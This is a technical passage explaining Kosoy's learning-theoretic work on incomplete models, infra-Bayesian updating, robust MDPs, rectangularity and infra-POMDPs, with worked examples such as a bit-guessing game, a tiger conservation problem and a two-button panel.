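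A further problem is that D_E can be far larger than the original eluder dimension, because Kosoy's definition lets the required precision differ between state-action pairs and takes the largest dimension over all ways of setting it. If each successive square of the warehouse requires twice the precision of the one before, two slip probabilities can be close enough to agree on all the earlier squares and still disagree on the next. D_E is therefore at least a million in the warehouse, where the original eluder dimension is 1. The theorem's advantage is clearest for finite classes, because the limit of N(N − 1)/2 still applies to them.

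The local dimension D_L can also be large. If 20 switches change at random at once, there are about a million possible next states, and the hypotheses may allow distributions that differ in nearly as many directions. Kosoy pointed out that an equivalent MDP can update the switches one at a time. Each step then has only two possible outcomes, so D_L is at most 2, but every original step becomes 20 steps.

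Kosoy proved a similar bound for imperceptible rewards, again with visible states. The reward is unknown because the agent doesn't know what the states mean. For example, a robot that has to sort balls by weight can see which are gold and which are silver, but must find out which metal is heavier. The bound's leading term depends on the dimensions of the class of possible reward functions and on how long it takes to estimate the reward. This term shrinks with the cube root of (1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ)), while the bound for known rewards shrinks with the square root. At a horizon of 100 million steps, the cube root is about 0.006 and the square root is about 0.0004. Kosoy left the POMDP case for later work because the analysis is more complicated.

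### Are continuous MDPs much more powerful than finite ones?

The grid calculation gives some support to the conjecture, made in the forum debate about finite MDPs, that compact Lipschitz MDPs are not much more powerful than finite ones. If the dimension, the Lipschitz constants and γ are fixed and γL_p < 1, a finite MDP can approximate the continuous one to any desired accuracy.

Kosoy objected that finite MDPs can only approximate many continuous ones, and that some continuous MDPs, such as belief MDPs, are far harder to solve. For example, a POMDP with 100 hidden states has a short description, but a grid of its beliefs with a spacing of about 0.1 has more points than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some other method might avoid the grid, but an efficient general method is unlikely because planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete.

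Kosoy's instrumental states give a further reason to doubt the conjecture. After each observation, the environment's probabilities for everything that follows form a new instrumental state, which an agent that knows the environment can calculate. Every environment with finitely many actions and observations is therefore an MDP on a compact space, and its transitions are Lipschitz with a constant that depends only on λ and the number of observations. So requiring compactness and Lipschitz continuity excludes none of these environments, including the two-button panel and the password game, unless the dimension and the constant are also limited.

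Kosoy also suggested that the post's author was thinking only of algorithms with a nearly uniform prior over transitions, which can learn about a state only by visiting it. An agent with a more structured prior can learn much faster, as Osband and Van Roy's work shows.

But a small eluder dimension doesn't make planning easier. Posterior sampling still has to compute the best policy for each hypothesis it draws, and in a general finite MDP this takes time that grows with the number of states. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that a world of n objects, each with m possible conditions, has mⁿ states, which is 10²⁰ for 20 objects with 10 conditions each.

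The agenda lists several kinds of structure that an algorithm could exploit instead. In MDPs with linear features, transitions depend linearly on a limited number of known quantities, and kernel MDPs extend this idea. Kosoy's *compositional polytope-MDPs* combine non-interacting parts with processes that run on different timescales. Computing their best policy takes time polynomial in the length of their description, but the description has to fit the environment.

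A grid doesn't need that kind of structure, but its predictions are slightly wrong because it replaces every state in a cell with one representative. Kosoy instead lets an opponent choose the exact position within the cell, which requires a model that can leave some predictions unspecified.

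## Writing an incomplete model of the environment

An *incomplete model* predicts only what its designer knows. Formally, it is a convex set of environments, any of which may be the true one, and it assigns them no probabilities. Economists call this kind of ignorance *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the example of a sensor that reports 0, 1 or 2 and picks its report at random 30% of the time. Each report therefore has a probability of at least 0.1 at every step, whatever the sensor is measuring. A model can include only this constraint and leave everything else open. It then contains every environment that an agent could observe through such a sensor, including environments far too complicated for the agent to simulate. At each step, the probability distributions the model allows form a closed convex set, called a *credal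 set*.

A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Convexity is a natural requirement, because if two environments are both possible, so is a random choice between them. Requiring it doesn't change a policy's worst-case expected reward, because the policy's expected reward in a mixture is an average of its expected rewards in the environments being mixed, and so can't be lower than the worst of them.

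### Guaranteed value

The *guaranteed value* of a policy π under an incomplete model Φ is its expected reward in the worst environment the model allows:

min over μ in Φ of E[U | π, μ]

An imagined opponent, often called Murphy, knows the agent's policy and picks the environment that minimises the agent's reward. The agent chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed value, and gets more than that value if the real environment is less hostile.

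Suppose an agent guesses a sequence of bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. According to its model, every even-numbered bit is 1. The odd-numbered bits can be anything and may depend on the agent's earlier guesses, but no bit depends on the agent's guess about that bit.

An agent that guesses 1 on the even bits and tosses a fair coin for the odd ones gets all the even bits right. On each odd bit it has a 50% chance of being right, whatever the bit is. Its guaranteed value is therefore 75%. No policy has a better guarantee, because the opponent could also choose the odd bits by tossing a coin.

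A deterministic agent does worse, with a guaranteed value of at most 50%, because the opponent can work out each guess in advance and set every odd bit to its opposite.

The higher guarantee requires a source of randomness that the opponent can't predict. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Alex Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy, does not assume that the agent has one. In this theory the agent's own choices are deterministic, and any random number generator it uses is part of the environment. The generator may be biased or readable by others, for example in a nanobot too small to contain a good one. If the model does not specify the generator's quality, the guarantee in the bit example falls back to 50%.

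In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan (2022) asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the convex set. One technical problem Kosoy raised is what such an average would mean in a space with infinitely many dimensions. The bit example shows a practical problem. The natural average treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses, so every way of guessing them has the same expected reward, and the agent has no reason to randomise. If it always guesses 1, its guaranteed value is only 50%.

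### Learning which guarantee applies

An agent usually doesn't know in advance which incomplete model holds. In the 2018 agenda, Kosoy calls a class of incomplete models *learnable* if there is a learning rule, with a policy π_γ for each time discount γ, such that for every model Φ in the class

max over π of min over μ in Φ of E[U | π, μ] − min over μ in Φ of E[U | π_γ, μ] → 0 as γ → 1

The first term is the best guarantee available to an agent that knows Φ from the start, and the second is the learner's guarantee under Φ. When every model contains only one environment, this is the ordinary definition of a learnable class.

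For example, suppose the class contains two models. In one, the even bits are always 1 and the odd bits are arbitrary. In the other, it is the other way round. The agent can guess 1 until it sees a 0. If the 0 is at an odd position, the first model must be correct, so from then on the agent guesses 1 on even bits and tosses a coin for odd bits. If the 0 is at an even position, it does the reverse.

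This learner loses at most half a unit of reward on average, at the first 0, compared with an agent that knew the right model. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives a regret of at most (1 − γ)/2, or 0.005 at γ = 0.99, so the class is learnable. If no 0 ever appears, the agent guesses every bit correctly, though it never learns which model its designer intended.

This kind of learning needs a weaker assumption than realizability. The class only has to contain an incomplete model that includes the true environment. If several models include it, the agent eventually does at least as well as the best of their guarantees.

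A model that specifies less about the environment gives a weaker guarantee. If the odd bits alternate between 0 and 1 but no model in the class includes this pattern, the agent may never predict more than 75% of all bits correctly. At the extreme, a model that allows every environment is always true, but the value it guarantees is usually zero.

Leaving more of the environment unspecified can also hide a failure by lowering the benchmark used to measure regret. The two environments of the two-button panel are not learnable as separate models, but a single incomplete model that contains both is trivially learnable. The best value an agent can guarantee under this model is 1/2, which it achieves by pressing a random button. The agent then has no regret, although it has a 50% chance of going to hell. To interpret a low regret, one therefore has to check what value the benchmark guarantees.

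### A prior over incomplete models

A prior ζ can assign a probability to each incomplete model in a class. Chance then draws a model, and the opponent picks an environment from it. Kosoy combines these two steps into a single incomplete model, the *incomplete prior*. It contains every mixture that can be formed by taking one environment from each model and weighting it by that model's probability. Because the opponent can choose separately for each model, the guaranteed value of a policy is

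Σ over Φ of ζ(Φ) · min over μ in Φ of E[U | π, μ]

The policy that maximises this average is the counterpart of a Bayes-optimal policy. With equal probabilities on the two bit models, an agent that always guesses 1 has a guaranteed value of 50%, as does one that always tosses a coin. An agent that assumes the even bits are fixed gets 75% if right and 25% if wrong, which also averages 50%. The learner described above gets nearly 75% under both models, so the best policy for this prior must adapt to what it sees.

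The theorem about countable classes in *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* also holds for incomplete models. If a countable class of incomplete models is learnable, then the optimal policies for any prior that gives each model a positive probability also learn it.

One commentator found this combination strange, asking why an agent that can't assign probabilities to environments should be able to assign them to models. Kosoy answered that the agent might start from a simplicity prior over detailed hypotheses that are too complex to use, then replace each one with a simpler incomplete model that contains it, keeping the probability. The prior also expresses how quickly the agent should learn each model, since it is reasonable to accept more regret while learning a complex one. A designer who dislikes these probabilities can instead require low regret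 under every model in the class, as in Kosoy's later papers.

### Fuzzy models

An incomplete model either allows an environment or rules it out. Kosoy's *fuzzy models* instead give each environment a degree of membership φ(μ) between 0 and 1, with at least one environment at 1. The value of a policy is then

min over μ of (E[U | π, μ] + 1 − φ(μ))

An environment with full membership counts as before. In an environment with membership 0.6, the agent's score is its reward plus 0.4. If the agent's guaranteed value is otherwise 0.75, this environment lowers it only if the agent's reward there is less than 0.35. An environment with membership 0 has no effect, because the agent's score there is always at least 1.

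Fuzzy models can express goals that don't describe the environment at all. Suppose a designer has a policy π and wants the agent to do at least as well as π, whatever the environment is. The membership of each environment can be set to the reward that π would earn there:

φ_π(μ) = E[U | π, μ]

The value of another policy π′ is then 1 minus the largest amount by which it falls short of π in any environment. The policy π itself has the maximum value of 1. Learning this fuzzy model therefore means the agent's shortfall relative to π goes to zero in every environment. Kosoy describes the result as a hybrid of model-based learning, which predicts the environment, and model-free learning, which only compares policies.

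However, some goals that can be expressed cannot be achieved. For example, one fuzzy model could require the agent to do at least as well as a policy that presses A, and another could require it to do at least as well as a policy that presses B. No agent can learn both, for the same reason that no agent can learn the panel.

### From forecasting to infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy first used incomplete models for forecasting, where the agent predicts a sequence but can't influence it. Earlier theory mostly covered two cases. In the first, the true distribution belongs to a known class and the forecasts converge to it. In the second, nothing is known about the sequence, and the forecasts only have to be as good as those of the best model in the class. Kosoy places incomplete models between the two, because a very complex environment may still have simple features.

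The main theorem is that for any countable set of incomplete models (under mild technical conditions), there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model in the set that the environment satisfies. In one example, each bit at an odd position repeats the bit before it, and the other bits are arbitrary. The forecaster eventually assigns probability close to 1 to a match in the next pair, and to a match in the pair any fixed number of steps ahead. This holds even if an adversary chooses the arbitrary bits after seeing the forecasts.

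The proof treats the forecasts as prices in an imaginary betting market. A fixed-point theorem shows that there are always prices at which the gamblers together make no profit. A gambler with a limited budget can then make only a limited profit. For each incomplete model, Kosoy constructs gamblers whose bets make money when the model holds and the prices contradict it. These gamblers can't keep winning, so the prices must approach the model. The method adapts *logical induction*, an earlier algorithm that uses a similar market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

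The 2018 agenda extended this approach to agents that act by having them maximise their guaranteed value. Kosoy and Appel then looked for a rule for updating such an agent's model after an observation. They found no good rule for plain sets of environments, and their solution became infra-Bayesianism.

### Updating without changing plans

An update rule is *dynamically consistent* if an agent that follows it never has a reason to abandon the plan it considered best at the start. Ordinary Bayesian updating is dynamically consistent, but Diffractor and Vanessa use a coin example to show that updating each environment in a set separately is not.

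An agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments. In COPY, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it names the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin shows tails, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

When the coin shows tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. That leaves two deterministic plans:

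| Answer if the coin shows heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails" every time. But suppose the agent sees heads and updates each environment separately. Heads was equally likely in both, so seeing it rules out neither. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a guaranteed value of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

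The agent has lost track of the reward it would have received if the coin had shown tails, which was worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The infra-Bayesian update keeps that amount for each environment, together with the probability of what the agent saw. After heads, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The minimums are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as in the table, so the agent says "tails".

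The best answer can therefore depend on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. If it had planned to say "heads" when the coin showed tails, the amounts to remember would be 0 and 0.25. Saying "heads" when the coin shows heads would then guarantee a value of 0.25 and saying "tails" would guarantee 0, so the agent should say "heads". A Bayesian agent doesn't need this record because it has only one mixed environment, so the remembered amount is the same for every action and cancels out of the comparison.

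An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set of pairs, each made up of probabilities that need not add up to 1 and a constant for the expected reward in branches that did not occur.

Economists had studied both parts of this theory. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved in 1989 that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising the minimum expected utility over a closed convex set of probability distributions. The axioms allow for *ambiguity aversion*, such as preferring a bet on a fair coin to a bet on an urn with an unknown mixture of colours. In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler studied update rules that compare actions after an event by fixing what would have happened if the event had not occurred. The infra-Bayesian constant plays the same role. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorems describe consistent preferences, while Kosoy and Appel wanted to prove what an agent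 with such preferences can learn.

Because the opponent sees the policy before choosing an environment, infra-Bayesianism can also represent environments that predict the agent. Diffractor and Vanessa include one environment for each policy that a predictor might expect, and give the agent an enormous reward if it ever deviates from the expected policy. To avoid giving this reward, the opponent always picks the environment whose prediction is correct.

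### Is worst-case reasoning too pessimistic?

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only within each model. This is the reply to the common objection that sensible people don't plan for the worst case. For example, someone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody makes decisions on that basis. A model can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this model holds, so it stays pessimistic only about what it can't learn.

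A second version of the objection, raised in the discussion of the introduction to infra-Bayesianism, concerns an agent choosing between slot machines while a meteor might be about to hit the building. Appel replied that the agent could assign 95% probability to a model in which the game proceeds normally and 5% to a model in which anything could happen. Under the second model, the agent may die whatever it does, so every action has a guaranteed value of 0 and the model doesn't affect which machine the agent chooses.

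The critic answered that some actions would still have value, such as saying a tearful goodbye. Suppose the best machine is worth 0.6 without a meteor and 0 with one, while saying goodbye is worth 0.1 in either case. Under the 95% prior on no meteor, gambling is worth 0.57, so the agent gambles. But if a single incomplete model doesn't specify whether the meteor comes, gambling has a guaranteed value of 0, so the agent says goodbye. Appel accepted this for complete uncertainty about the meteor. With the prior, the meteor would affect only choices that sacrifice little if it doesn't come, such as calling one's parents.

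Another defence is that an infra-Bayesian agent can behave the same way as a Bayesian agent with a suitable prior. If the agent has random bits that the environment can't predict, its best policy and the opponent's best strategy form an equilibrium of a zero-sum game. The agent's policy is then an optimal response to the opponent's strategy, which acts as a prior. In the bit example, that strategy is to toss a coin for each odd bit. This counters the objection that others could reliably exploit an agent with no single prior. However, the prior may still be unreasonable, because it depends on the agent's goals and favours whatever would hurt the agent most.

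The first two replies depend on what the hypothesis class contains. An agent stops guarding against meteors only if it has a true model that limits how likely they are, or gives enough probability to a model that leaves them out. One sceptic suspected that models good enough for an agent to act well would have to be infeasibly detailed, as Bayesian hypotheses are. No general theorem rules this out. The case for incomplete models therefore depends on finding classes whose models are simple enough to learn and still guarantee a useful reward.

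### Other answers to unrealizability

An *agnostic* guarantee ensures that the learner does nearly as well as the best in a class of complete models, even if all of them are wrong. As Kosoy notes, such guarantees usually cover only forecasts of the near future, because there is too little data to test predictions about the distant future. A forecaster that has learned an incomplete model can predict much further ahead.

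A good overall score also does not show where the errors are. In the bit example, a forecaster could make up for poor predictions of the even bits with lucky guesses on the odd ones. An agent's model could predict nearly every step correctly and still be wrong about the one button that leads to hell. Even for passive Bayesian inference, the best result that Diffractor and Vanessa found in the literature relies on ergodicity, which roughly means that long-run averages converge to the same values regardless of where the process started.

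A second approach makes the hypothesis class so large that it should contain the truth. Solomonoff's *simplicity prior*, which AIXI uses, includes every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. But it can miss simple patterns when the rest of the sequence is not computable. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who built a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits are chosen using the Solomonoff predictor's own forecasts. However long it runs on this sequence, the predictor still sometimes gives the correct even bit a probability well below 1.

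A normalised version of the predictor, whose probabilities always add up to 1, does learn such patterns. But it is still uncomputable, so no real agent can run it. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, priors that limit the computing resources of each hypothesis usually produce agents that are computable but intractable.

The third approach uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can consult the same oracle. A program could threaten a contradiction by querying the oracle on whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random, so the program outputs each bit half the time. Agents with a shared reflective oracle can therefore include one another among their hypotheses without an endless chain of simulations.

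Kusum uses this property to learn incomplete models. Each model gives computable lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is 1. The proof compares the predictor with a modified copy that moves any forecast outside these bounds to the nearest bound. With a reflective oracle, this copy is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so its total score can exceed the predictor's by only a limited amount, which depends on the length of the bounds' description.

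In every environment that respects the bounds, the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than ε is therefore at most

(K + C) · ln 2 / (2ε²)

where K is the length of the shortest description of the bounds in bits and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the predictor misses by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average, however long the sequence is. Kosoy's forecasting theorem covers more general models but gives no such number.

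Reflective oracles and incomplete models can therefore work together, but the oracle is a strong assumption because no computer can implement one exactly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that there are many different reflective oracles, and the agents can model one another only if they all use the same one, which in effect requires someone to have coordinated their designs. Kusum's theorem is also limited to prediction and does not cover action.

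An incomplete model requires no such coordination. It can specify what is known about another agent's behaviour and leave the rest to the opponent. But the guarantees for finite MDPs relied on revisiting states and estimating transition tables, which a learning algorithm cannot do with an arbitrary convex set of environments.

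## Restricting an incomplete model to a stochastic game

Planning with an arbitrary convex set of environments is impractical, because the worst case can depend on the whole history and on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently. In the 2018 agenda, Kosoy therefore proposed a restricted kind of incomplete model, the finite stochastic game. It has finitely many states, like a finite MDP, but at each step an opponent chooses whatever the model leaves unspecified. Such a model is true if the world behaves, at every step, in a way that the opponent's moves allow, even if the world isn't a finite MDP.

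### An MDP with an opponent

In a *stochastic game*, an agent and an opponent both see the current state s. The agent picks an action a, the opponent picks a move b, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a, b). The next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a, b). The opponent tries to minimize the agent's total reward.

To write an incomplete model in this form, a designer gives each state and action a credal set T(s, a) of next-state distributions, from which the opponent chooses one. If the set is a polytope, the opponent needs only its finitely many corners as moves, because the worst case for the agent always occurs at a corner. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls these models infra-MDPs.

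For example, a conservation group decides each year whether to protect a tiger population from poachers. With protection, the tigers have a 6% chance of dying out that year. Without it, the chance is between 8% and 20%, depending on how well the tigers' territories are connected, which the group can't measure. The game has two states, alive and extinct. The opponent chooses only the risk in a year without protection, and its two corner moves are 8% and 20%.

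This model is true of many environments that are not two-state MDPs. The risk could rise when prey is scarce, or depend on what loggers did thirty years ago, as long as it stays between 8% and 20%. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) uses the same kind of opponent, which can pick any distribution in the set and base its choice on the entire history.

### Shapley's recursion

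Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953 and showed that their values satisfy a recursion. With rewards scaled so that the total lies between 0 and 1, it is

V(s) = val [ (1 − γ) · r(s, a, b) + γ · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a, b) · V(s′) ]

Here val is the value of a one-step game, the highest expected payoff the agent can guarantee when both players move at once and may randomize their moves. A planner can start from any guess for V, compute the right-hand side for every state, and repeat with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9, 44 rounds remove at least 99% of it.

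Operations researchers study the same problem under the name *robust MDPs*. In 2005, Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published a version in which the opponent chooses a distribution from the credal set after the agent has acted:

V(s) = max over a of [ (1 − γ) · r(s, a) + γ · min over θ in T(s, a) of Σₛ′ θ(s′) · V(s′) ]

If the credal sets are polytopes, the planner finds each minimum by comparing corners. With 100 states, 5 actions and 4 corners per set, a round takes about 200,000 multiplications, four times as many as for an ordinary MDP of the same size.

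Suppose a year with living tigers is worth 1, or 0.8 if the group pays for protection, and γ = 0.9. Protecting them every year is worth 0.52. Never protecting them is worth 0.58 if the risk is always 8% and 0.36 if it is always 20%. The opponent would pick 20%, so the agent protects the tigers. If the agent knew the risk was 8%, it would not pay for protection.

### Rectangularity

The robust recursion finds a separate minimum for each state and action. This is correct only if the opponent's choice for one state-action pair doesn't restrict its choices for the others, a condition called *(s, a)-rectangularity*. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with two unknown probabilities, p in one state and q in another. The condition holds if each can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9 regardless of the other, so that the possible pairs form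 a square, but fails if q depends on p. The weaker condition of *s-rectangularity* lets the opponent's choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other, but not its choices for different states.

The earlier choice between COPY and REVERSE HEADS is not rectangular, because the opponent picks one environment for both results of the coin toss. The agent's best plan, always saying "tails", has a guaranteed value of 0.5. In the rectangular version, the opponent can choose after the toss. If the coin shows heads, it picks whichever environment gives the agent's answer a reward of 0. If the coin shows tails, the agent can still guarantee 0.5 by saying "tails". The guaranteed value therefore falls to 0.25.

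In return, the agent no longer has to remember the rewards it would have received if the coin had landed the other way. The opponent's choices after one outcome don't affect its choices after the other, so the best plan before the toss is still best after it. In a rectangular game with discounted rewards, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether the opponent must choose once for each state-action pair or can choose again at every visit. Bovy and colleagues credit this result to Iyengar. If the agent's policy depends only on the state, the opponent faces the same problem at every visit and has no reason to change its choice. In the tiger example, the opponent would pick 20% every year even if it could vary the risk.

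Without rectangularity, even computing the guaranteed value of a known policy can be NP-hard, as a variant of the earlier satisfiability construction shows. At the start, the opponent permanently assigns a truth value to each of n variables. Chance then draws one of m clauses. The agent makes no decisions, and goes to hell if the clause is true and to heaven if it is false. Its guaranteed value is 0 exactly when some assignment makes every clause true, so computing this value would solve the satisfiability problem.

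The difficulty comes from variables that appear in several clauses. If the opponent could choose their values again after seeing the clause, it could make any clause true, and the guaranteed value would always be 0. That value is easy to compute but may be far too low. With the two clauses "x" and "not x", an opponent that must set x in advance can make only one of them true, so the correct value is 1/2.

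A designer can always replace a linked set of environments with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The guarantee remains valid because the opponent only gains options, but it may be much weaker, as these examples show.

### Cutting an infinite state space into cells

Kosoy's 2018 proposal also covers environments with infinitely many states. The designer divides the state space into finitely many cells, which become the states of the game. The agent's policy depends only on the current cell, and the opponent chooses the exact point x inside it. This gives the recursion

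V(i) = max over a of min over x in cell i of [ (1 − γ) · r(x, a) + γ · Σⱼ p(j | x, a) · V(j) ]

where p(j | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from x to cell j. The credal set for cell i and action a consists of the distributions over cells that a can produce from points in i, together with their mixtures.

The true environment is one of those the game allows, because the opponent could always choose the point where the agent really is. Any policy for the game therefore earns at least its guaranteed value in the true environment, however coarse the cells are and even if the rewards or transitions are discontinuous. A designer who knows the transitions only roughly can enlarge the credal sets without losing the guarantee.

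Suppose that a robot's position x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every step, whatever the robot does. A safe action pays 0.4 and a risky one pays x. An agent that used the exact position would take the risk whenever x is above 0.4 and earn

0.4 × 0.4 + ∫ from 0.4 to 1 of x dx = 0.16 + 0.42 = 0.58

on average. With two cells, the risky action guarantees nothing in the lower half and 0.5 in the upper half. The agent therefore plays safe in the lower half and takes the risk in the upper half, which guarantees an average of (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45.

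With ten cells, the agent can guarantee 0.4 in each of the five lowest cells, and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the other five. The average guarantee is 0.55, and it rises to 0.577 with a hundred cells.

The agent's actual reward is higher than these guarantees because positions inside a cell are random, rather than chosen by an adversary. The two-cell policy earns 0.575, almost as much as the optimum. Most of the gap between 0.45 and 0.58 therefore comes from the pessimistic prediction, and only a small part comes from the agent ignoring its exact position.

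To show that the guarantee approaches the optimum, a designer needs a continuity assumption again. Suppose the MDP is Lipschitz and the cells have side δ. Let L_V = L_r/(1 − γL_p), as before, be the most that the total future reward can change per unit of distance, and let e be the largest amount by which the game undervalues any state. Moving the agent within its cell costs at most L_V · δ, and undervaluing the next state costs at most another γe. Therefore e ≤ L_V · δ + γe, so e is at most L_V · δ/(1 − γ). On the scale from 0 to 1, this means

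loss ≤ L_r · δ / (1 − γL_p)

This bound is smaller than the earlier one for a grid of representative states by a factor of 2/(1 − γ). A representative state can make an action look better than it is, so the planner may choose a policy that earns less than predicted. The game never overestimates an action's value, so its policy can't earn less than predicted.

With γ = 0.9 and L_r = L_p = 1, cells of side 0.01 are now enough to limit the loss to 0.1. This takes a million cells in three dimensions, compared with 8 billion for the representative grid. Ten dimensions still require 10²⁰ cells, because the number of cells grows exponentially with dimension even with the opponent.

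### The cost of choosing afresh

The opponent can pick a new point every time, even when the true point stays fixed. Suppose a cell contains two points. Action a gives a reward of 1 at the first point and 0 at the second, and action b does the reverse. The agent acts twice and sees its reward after each action.

If the point stays fixed, the agent can try a and switch to b if it gets nothing, which guarantees a total reward of 1. If the opponent chooses the point again after seeing each action, it can always pick the one where that action pays nothing, and the guarantee is 0. An agent with a coin that the opponent can't predict does better in some cases:

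| When the opponent picks the point | Guaranteed total, deterministic agent | Guaranteed total, agent with a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before the first action | 1 | 1.5 |
| Before each action | 0 | 1 |
| After each action | 0 | 0 |

The difference grows with time. Over 100 steps, a deterministic agent can guarantee 99 if the point stays fixed, but still nothing if the point can change. In Kosoy's reduction, the opponent picks the point at each transition, before the agent's next action. This order doesn't help a deterministic agent, because the opponent can predict its actions.

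The same problem arises when a planner divides beliefs into cells. On the two-button panel with an 85% reliable label and γ = 0.99, the best policy earns about 0.95. Suppose the planner divides the probability that heaven is behind A into three cells, with boundaries at 0.2 and 0.8. The best policy for the resulting game reads the label until the belief leaves the middle cell, then presses the more likely button. It guarantees 0.79 but actually earns 0.84, because a single reading always moves the belief out of the middle cell.

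Further cuts at 0.05 and 0.95 raise the guarantee to 0.91. The agent now waits until one button leads by two readings, and actually earns 0.94. But with the cuts at 0.04 and 0.96 instead, the guarantee stays at 0.79. In the cell between 0.8 and 0.96, the opponent can set the belief just above 0.8. Another reading of "A" raises it to 0.958, which is still in the same cell, so the opponent can move it back down. Evidence therefore never accumulates, and waiting for more readings doesn't improve the guarantee.

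A designer who uses belief cells must therefore place the boundaries so that a typical observation moves the belief into a new cell from anywhere in the old one. Smaller cells make this easier, but they also make the game larger.

### Adding hidden state

Another solution is to treat the point as a hidden state that the opponent picks once, at the start. This requires a *robust POMDP*, in which an opponent picks some of the probabilities within limits. Kosoy's version is the infra-POMDP. In the two-point example, the opponent picks the initial hidden state, which never changes, and the agent can again guarantee a reward of 1.

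However, planning becomes harder. An ordinary POMDP is the special case in which the opponent has no choices, so planning over a finite horizon is at least PSPACE-hard. The agent also can't compute a single belief, because the update depends on opponent choices that it doesn't see.

Suppose the label on the panel has an unknown reliability between 70% and 90%. After one reading of "A", the probability that heaven is behind A is between 0.7 and 0.9. If the next reading is "B" and the reliability hasn't changed, the two readings cancel and the probability is exactly 0.5. But if the opponent can change the reliability between readings, the probability could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.79.

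Bovy and colleagues use the word *stickiness* for the rule that determines when the opponent's choices become permanent. In their example, a delivery drone has a dented blade that makes it drift with an unknown but constant probability, so the opponent should fix that probability from the start. The wind keeps changing, so the opponent should be able to choose its effect again at each step. In an intermediate case, a city is still deciding where to put the monitors for its no-fly zones, so the drone's chance of detection can vary until the monitors are in place and is fixed after that.

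In fully observed rectangular games with discounted rewards, the value is the same whether the opponent fixes its choices at the start or can change them later. Bovy and colleagues show that the value can differ when states are hidden, even if the choices for different state-action pairs are independent. In their finite-horizon example, the agent can guarantee 66⅔ if the opponent's choices are fixed and 65½ if they can change. With hidden states, the agent's actions depend on its memory, so its behaviour in a given state can vary from visit to visit, and the opponent gains by responding to earlier observations.

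The order of moves can also matter. In another of their examples, a single probability p affects both of the agent's actions. An opponent that moves second sets p to 0.1 if the agent takes action a and to 0.9 if it takes action b, which limits the agent to 30. An opponent that moves first does best with p = 0.5, and an agent that picks its action by tossing a coin then gets 150. The only thing hidden in this example is the agent's next action. A deterministic agent, whose next action is predictable, can guarantee only 30 in either order.

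A designer also has to decide what the opponent can see. Suppose a parcel is on the left or right side of a roof, with equal probability, and the opponent chooses which side a gust of wind will hit. An opponent that can see the parcel blows it away every time, while the parcel survives half the time if the opponent can't see it. Real wind doesn't depend on where the parcel is, so it would be unrealistic to let the opponent see the parcel here, although an opponent representing a thief might well see it.

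Earlier algorithms often left these assumptions implicit, so two of them could return different "optimal" policies for what looked like the same problem. Bovy and colleagues make the assumptions explicit by converting a robust POMDP into a *partially observable stochastic game*, in which each player has its own observations. The game's state includes the original hidden state and the choices that the opponent can no longer change. Each policy has the same value in the game as in the robust POMDP.

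Bovy and colleagues also proved that these games have a *Nash equilibrium* over a finite horizon, a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. The agent therefore has a best policy, and the highest value it can guarantee equals the lowest value to which the opponent can limit it. They left open whether this also holds for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon.

In an infra-POMDP, the opponent sees the hidden state and all past actions, and can choose again at every step. This is the safest assumption when a designer doesn't know what the opponent can see or when it can choose. An opponent with more information and freedom can imitate one with less, so a guarantee against the stronger opponent also holds against the weaker one. But in the two-point example that guarantee was 0, so it is worth using any knowledge about what stays fixed. An infra-POMDP can include whatever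 stays fixed in the hidden state, as long as there are only finitely many possibilities for it.

### What finite games cannot express

An infra-POMDP with an unlimited number of hidden states can represent any incomplete model. In this representation, each hidden state consists of a complete environment and the history so far. The opponent picks an environment at the start, and that environment determines what happens from then on. With finitely many hidden states, an infra-POMDP cannot express some simple constraints.

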